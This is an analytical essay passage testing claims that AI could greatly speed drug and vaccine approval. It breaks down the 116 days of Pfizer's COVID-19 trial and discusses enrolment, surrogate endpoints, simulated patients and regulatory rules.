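Her best example is osteoporosis. Scientists can test candidate drugs on a type of rat whose response predicts the human one unusually well, and 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet the length and cost of the trials led companies to lose interest in drugs that would probably have worked, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. The trials have to wait for fractures, which are infrequent even among high-risk patients, so they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three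 to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

Teslo is right that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. But a larger effect does shorten an event-driven trial, and Amodei's argument is mainly about the size of the effect. By the standard formula, a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 340 fractures for a 90% chance of showing that the drug works at all. If the drug prevents 70%, the trial needs about 40, and with the same number of patients it reaches that total in roughly a sixth of the time.

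Osteoporosis trials would not shrink that much in practice. A bone drug takes time to act, and a company may have to compare it with existing treatments instead of a placebo. That comparison leaves fewer fractures to count and a smaller difference to detect. Teslo accepts that investigators can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but she doesn't consider this a general solution.

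Scientists who use AI to design vaccines also expect to keep testing them in people, according to CIDRAP News' *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*. Lbachir BenMohamed, an immunologist developing a broad coronavirus vaccine, estimates that his team's laboratory and animal work on it took about four years and would have taken three times as long without machine learning. Peter McCaffrey of the University of Texas Medical Branch expects AI to lengthen the queue for hands-on experiments, because somebody still has to make each candidate, inject it into a mouse and measure the result.

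Amodei similarly told Patel that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle, and he wants to reform rules that date from an era of weak drugs with serious side effects. Teslo also wants regulatory reform, but they disagree about how much of the delay better drugs would eliminate.

### Where Pfizer's 116 days went

Pfizer's COVID-19 trial is a good test of this dispute, because the vaccine worked about as well as any developer could hope. The company gave the first injection on 27 July 2020 and applied for authorisation 116 days later, on 20 November. FDA reviewers used safety data from 38,000 participants, with a cutoff of 14 November (FDA, 2020). Half of these participants had received their first injection by about 25 August and their second by about 15 September, two months before the cutoff.

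The table follows the median participant because her dates determined when a trial could meet the FDA's rule. "Instant reasoning" means every calculation, decision and document is perfect and takes no time, while people, viruses and regulators still act at their own pace.

| Step | Days | What set its length | What instant reasoning would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First injection in the trial to the median participant's first injection | about 29 | Sites, staff and volunteers available in the first weeks | Nothing by itself; about 15 days if better planning had doubled the pace |
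| First dose to second dose | 21 | The dosing schedule | Nothing without a different schedule |
| Second dose to data cutoff | about 60 | The FDA's rule on safety follow-up | Nothing without a different rule |
| Data cutoff to submission | 6 | Checking records, analysis and writing | Up to 6 days |
| First possible case to the committee's review of 94 cases | 76, alongside the other steps | The infection rate, laboratory testing and the decision to drop the first interim look | Nothing, because safety follow-up took longer |

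If two months means eight weeks, which the FDA accepted in Janssen's case, enrolment accounts for 33 days and follow-up for 56. Either way, the dose gap and follow-up together took about 80 of the 116 days.

Software could most clearly have done the work of the final six days, but AI could have saved little time there. *Pfizer submits EUA request for COVID-19 vaccine* (Arthur, 2020) reports that Pfizer and BioNTech announced their final efficacy result on 18 November, four days after the cutoff, and filed two days later. They may have done much of the writing in advance. Good Morning America reported that BioNTech had already been sending data to the European regulator as it came in.

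If every participant had joined on the first day and the company had filed at the moment of the cutoff, the process would have skipped 35 days of enrolment and paperwork. It would still have taken 81 days, which is only about 1.4 times as fast.

There would probably have been enough cases by day 81, 16 October. If everyone had enrolled on 27 July, cases would have counted from 24 August. Even at half the daily risk that Moderna's placebo group faced early that autumn, 19,000 placebo recipients would have had about 100 cases by 16 October. Follow-up time would therefore still have limited how early the results could come.

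### Why a faster step saves so little

Computer scientists call the underlying rule Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

new total ÷ old total = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

The six days between cutoff and submission were 5% of Pfizer's total time, so making that step a million times faster would save only about 5%. Enrolment took a quarter of the total, so doubling its pace would save an eighth. Amodei used the same reasoning in his interview with Patel to explain why AI that writes code had made Anthropic's work only 15% to 20% faster.

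The law assumes that steps come one after another. When steps overlap, shortening one by a week may save less than a week, or nothing. If the FDA had required no follow-up, Pfizer would have gained about three weeks rather than 60 days, because it would still have had to wait for enough cases. Faster swab testing would not have made the application any earlier.

Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, counted 248 days from the announcement of the company's plans to the submission, according to ABC News' *Pfizer, BioNTech submit emergency authorization request to FDA Friday for COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). The first 132 days came before the first injection of the main trial, when the companies were choosing a vaccine and a dose, and the remaining 116 came after it. The FDA's decision took another 21 days. Together these periods make up the nine months in Amodei's essay.

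Good planning had already shortened the early stage. Pfizer started its study as a small early trial in the United States and then expanded it into the large one, so it didn't have to finish one trial before setting up the next. The first 360 participants in the expanded trial provided early data on safety and immune response, and any cases among them also counted toward the efficacy result, according to slides from the FDA. Smarter planners, human or artificial, could look for more ways to save time like this.

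### Could the vaccine have been approved in two months?

Amodei doesn't say when his two months would begin. If they began with Pfizer's announcement in March, they would have ended before the main trial started. On a more generous reading, they would begin with that trial's first injection and end with approval on 25 September.

Pfizer might have had an efficacy answer by then. Judging by the swab dates, the trial's 12th case had probably occurred by late September, and a dozen cases are usually enough to show that a vaccine with 95% efficacy works. This assumes that the laboratory confirmed the cases immediately and that the protocol allowed an analysis that early.

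A regulator deciding in September would have had much less safety evidence. The first recruits would have been at most 39 days past their second dose, and only about 19,000 participants would have been ten days past theirs. The regulator would have had to accept the risk of missing side effects that take a month or two to appear.

To authorise a vaccine in an emergency, the FDA must find that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. A more effective vaccine has larger benefits, especially when thousands of people are dying each week, so high efficacy could reasonably justify a shorter follow-up. But the vaccine was for healthy people, and a harmful one could have injured a great many before anyone noticed. Evidence that it prevented 95% of cases would not have shown whether it caused a side effect in the sixth week.

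Amodei's two months would therefore have required a different decision about risk as well as a good vaccine.

### Better vaccines and better forecasts

A more effective vaccine saves the most time in a trial that is short of cases. In Pfizer and Valneva's Lyme disease trial, there would probably have been one case or none among vaccinated participants, instead of an estimated four, if the vaccine had been 95% effective, and the trial would have passed easily.

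AI might help to produce such vaccines. Influenza vaccines are typically less than 50% effective against infection, partly because manufacturers need at least six months to make the doses, so experts have to predict the dominant strains in advance. CIDRAP News reports that in a ten-year retrospective study, VaxSeer, a machine learning system from MIT, was better than the World Health Organization's recommendations at predicting dominant strains and choosing vaccine strains to match them. Under the FDA's 2020 standard for COVID-19 vaccines, raising efficacy from 50% to 60% would cut the number of cases a trial needs by more than half.

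But the VaxSeer study measured how well the chosen strains matched the circulating ones, not how many people fell ill. Nobody can be sure how much illness a better match prevents until people receive the vaccine. The system was also trained on 20 years of data from 166 institutions in 136 countries, and no such archive exists for a new virus.

There is also a ceiling on what a better vaccine can save, because even a perfect one would still need seven cases.

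Better forecasts can help sponsors choose places where the disease is about to spread. The evidence that this saves much time is weak, because the trial's records fit poorly with the claim that Janssen's DELPHI model saved six to eight weeks. Forecasters also need prompt, honest local reporting of infections. Amodei's list of limits includes systems so unpredictable that even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. A better forecast would not have helped Pfizer in 2020, because its submission wasn't waiting for infections.

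### Enrolling people faster

Faster enrolment could have saved Pfizer more time than any other change that didn't require new biology or a new rule. In the first 29 days, 19,000 people joined the trial, or about 650 a day. That would have been four or five a day at each of the trial's 152 sites if all had been open. Enrolling the same number in a week would have required about 18 people a day at each site and saved up to 22 days.

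Each of the eighteen people enrolled per day had to hear about the trial, decide to join, travel to a clinic and pass a medical screening. Staff stored the vaccine below −60°C and had to thaw and dilute it before use. Investigators also have an ethical reason to start slowly, because they can stop the trial if a dangerous reaction appears among the first few hundred volunteers, before thousands more receive the injection.

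Teslo accepts that AI can already help somewhat by choosing sites, matching patients to trials and drafting applications. She gives no measurements of the time these uses save, and doubts that they will shorten trials much without regulatory reform. A sponsor could test whether the tools speed up enrolment by giving them to a randomly chosen group of its sites and comparing how quickly those sites and the others enrolled people. The result would depend on whether there were current records of who is eligible and willing, because AI can search such records but can't supply missing information.

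Running many trials at once, as Amodei's forecast requires, would make volunteers harder to find. A hundred trials the size of Pfizer's would need more than four million people and the equivalent of 15,200 sites. Investigators can recruit fewer people by comparing several vaccines with one shared placebo group, but each vaccine still needs its own recipients, and the trials would have to take some nurses and clinics from ordinary medical care.

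### Measuring something sooner

Both Amodei and Teslo want better surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as bone density for fractures or an antibody level for illness. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of ageing may be what lifespan research needs most, because otherwise investigators would have to follow people for decades.

AI could search old trials for measurements that predict outcomes, but a measurement must also be accepted as a trial endpoint. For bone density in osteoporosis trials, that took 12 years. Teslo blames data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for a measure that every competitor could use, and a slow, opaque approval process. Intelligence can help organise the data if their owners agree to share them. Vaccine researchers told CIDRAP News that some funders refuse to share data, and that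 laboratories' methods differ so much that algorithms can produce wrong conclusions from the combined results.

Analysis alone could not have produced an antibody measure for COVID-19 in early 2020, because no one had yet fallen ill despite vaccination. Even an established measure would not have brought Pfizer's submission forward. The company could have measured antibodies about 51 days after each person's first injection, but collecting the safety data took 81 days.

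### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is a computer model of how a real person would respond to a drug or vaccine. If the models were accurate enough, developers could use them to choose candidates, or in place of a placebo group or an entire trial.

Choosing which candidates to test in humans is the most promising use of greater intelligence. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 candidates would succeed in human trials, in line with Teslo's figure of 10%, and that a simulation correctly judges 95% of both the good and the bad candidates. It would pass 95 good candidates and 45 bad ones. The success rate in human trials would rise from 10% to 68%, and a developer would need about 1.5 attempts on average to find a working drug, instead of ten.

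Developers would reach a cure much sooner, even if each trial took as long as before. Amodei and Teslo can both be right about this case, because Amodei measures progress by when cures arrive and Teslo measures how long a trial takes. But if a regulator approved all 140 candidates based on the simulation, nearly a third would be failures.

The 95% accuracy is also generous. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, which only partly predict what happens in people. Duxin Sun, who directs an institute for AI-driven drug discovery at the University of Michigan, told CIDRAP News that no drug discovered through AI had yet made it through clinical trials. He isn't convinced that machine learning will predict unexpected side effects.

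Simulating the placebo group would let every volunteer have the vaccine, but it is risky because the result would depend on a forecast of how many would have fallen ill without it. If the model predicts 162 cases without the vaccine and 20 vaccinated volunteers fall ill, the vaccine appears to have 88% efficacy. But if infections were so rare that only 20 volunteers would have fallen ill without the vaccine, it does nothing. An error that large is realistic, since the Covasim forecast for Paris in 2020 was wrong by a factor of at least seven. A real placebo group removes the need for a forecast because it goes through the same epidemic as the vaccinated group.

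To replace the trial, a model would have to predict who catches the disease, how the immune system responds, whether that response prevents illness and what harm the vaccine does. Andrew Pollard, who directs the Oxford Vaccine Group, thinks machine learning might eventually predict immune responses, but his own work shows that this would take a lot of human data. His group is training an algorithm to help develop a vaccine against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes skin and bloodstream infections, after about 30 clinical trials failed to produce one. The group collects training data by safely exposing healthy volunteers to the bacterium and measuring their immune responses, but it does not have enough data yet.

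A developer could test a simulator by publishing its predictions before the results of real trials are known. If the predictions were right for many vaccines, including some that failed for surprising reasons, regulators might accept smaller trials. Building that record would take years, because each prediction can be checked only after a trial finishes.

### Biology, rules and labour

Pfizer's 116 days divide roughly as follows:

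| What sets the delay | Step in Pfizer's trial | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gap between doses | 21 | A vaccine that protects well after one dose |
| Rules and ethics | Safety follow-up | about 60 | A regulator willing to decide on less evidence |
| Planning and labour | Enrolment to the median participant, analysis and writing | about 35 | More sites ready on the first day, more staff, better software |

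Greater intelligence would most directly affect planning and labour, which made up 30% of the total. It could also change the other two, but more slowly. For example, a well-designed single-dose vaccine would have removed the 21-day gap between doses, if its protection had held up in a trial. Janssen's single-dose vaccine did protect people in its trial, though to a lesser degree.

The categories overlap. The follow-up rule was a human decision, but Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the FDA based it on how long side effects usually take to appear. How quickly people catch a disease depends on both biology and whether governments close schools. Rules can slow the work before a trial as well as during it. Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee reviews the study and the regulator only receives notice. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian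 sites can start giving a drug in about half the time American sites take, because American sites must go through both an ethics board and the FDA.

AI might help regulators write better rules, for example by calculating how many more side effects a shorter follow-up would miss and how many deaths it would prevent. People would still disagree about how to weigh harm to a healthy volunteer against the death of someone who never got the vaccine.

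### Slow diseases and rare ones

COVID-19 trials could be unusually quick because infections were frequent and symptoms often appeared within days. The wait for cases was therefore no longer than the safety follow-up.

Biology takes up far more of the trial schedule for many other diseases, including Lyme disease and osteoporosis. Saving the same 35 days of planning and labour with AI would shorten a four-year trial by about 2%. A trusted surrogate endpoint or a drug with a much larger effect would save far more time, so Teslo's hopes for better endpoints and Amodei's for better drugs matter more for these diseases than they did for COVID-19.

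In outbreaks of rare viruses, by contrast, most of the avoidable delay can come before the first injection. In Congo, the trial of Ervebo started about five months into the epidemic, even though the vaccine already existed. That delay was longer than Pfizer took to get from first injection to application. Preparing the trial in advance, as investigators did in Uganda, might have saved most of those months.

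Trial length also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 analysis of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. The analysis estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drugs easier to invent while trials for slow diseases remain long, companies may develop most of the new drugs for diseases with short trials.
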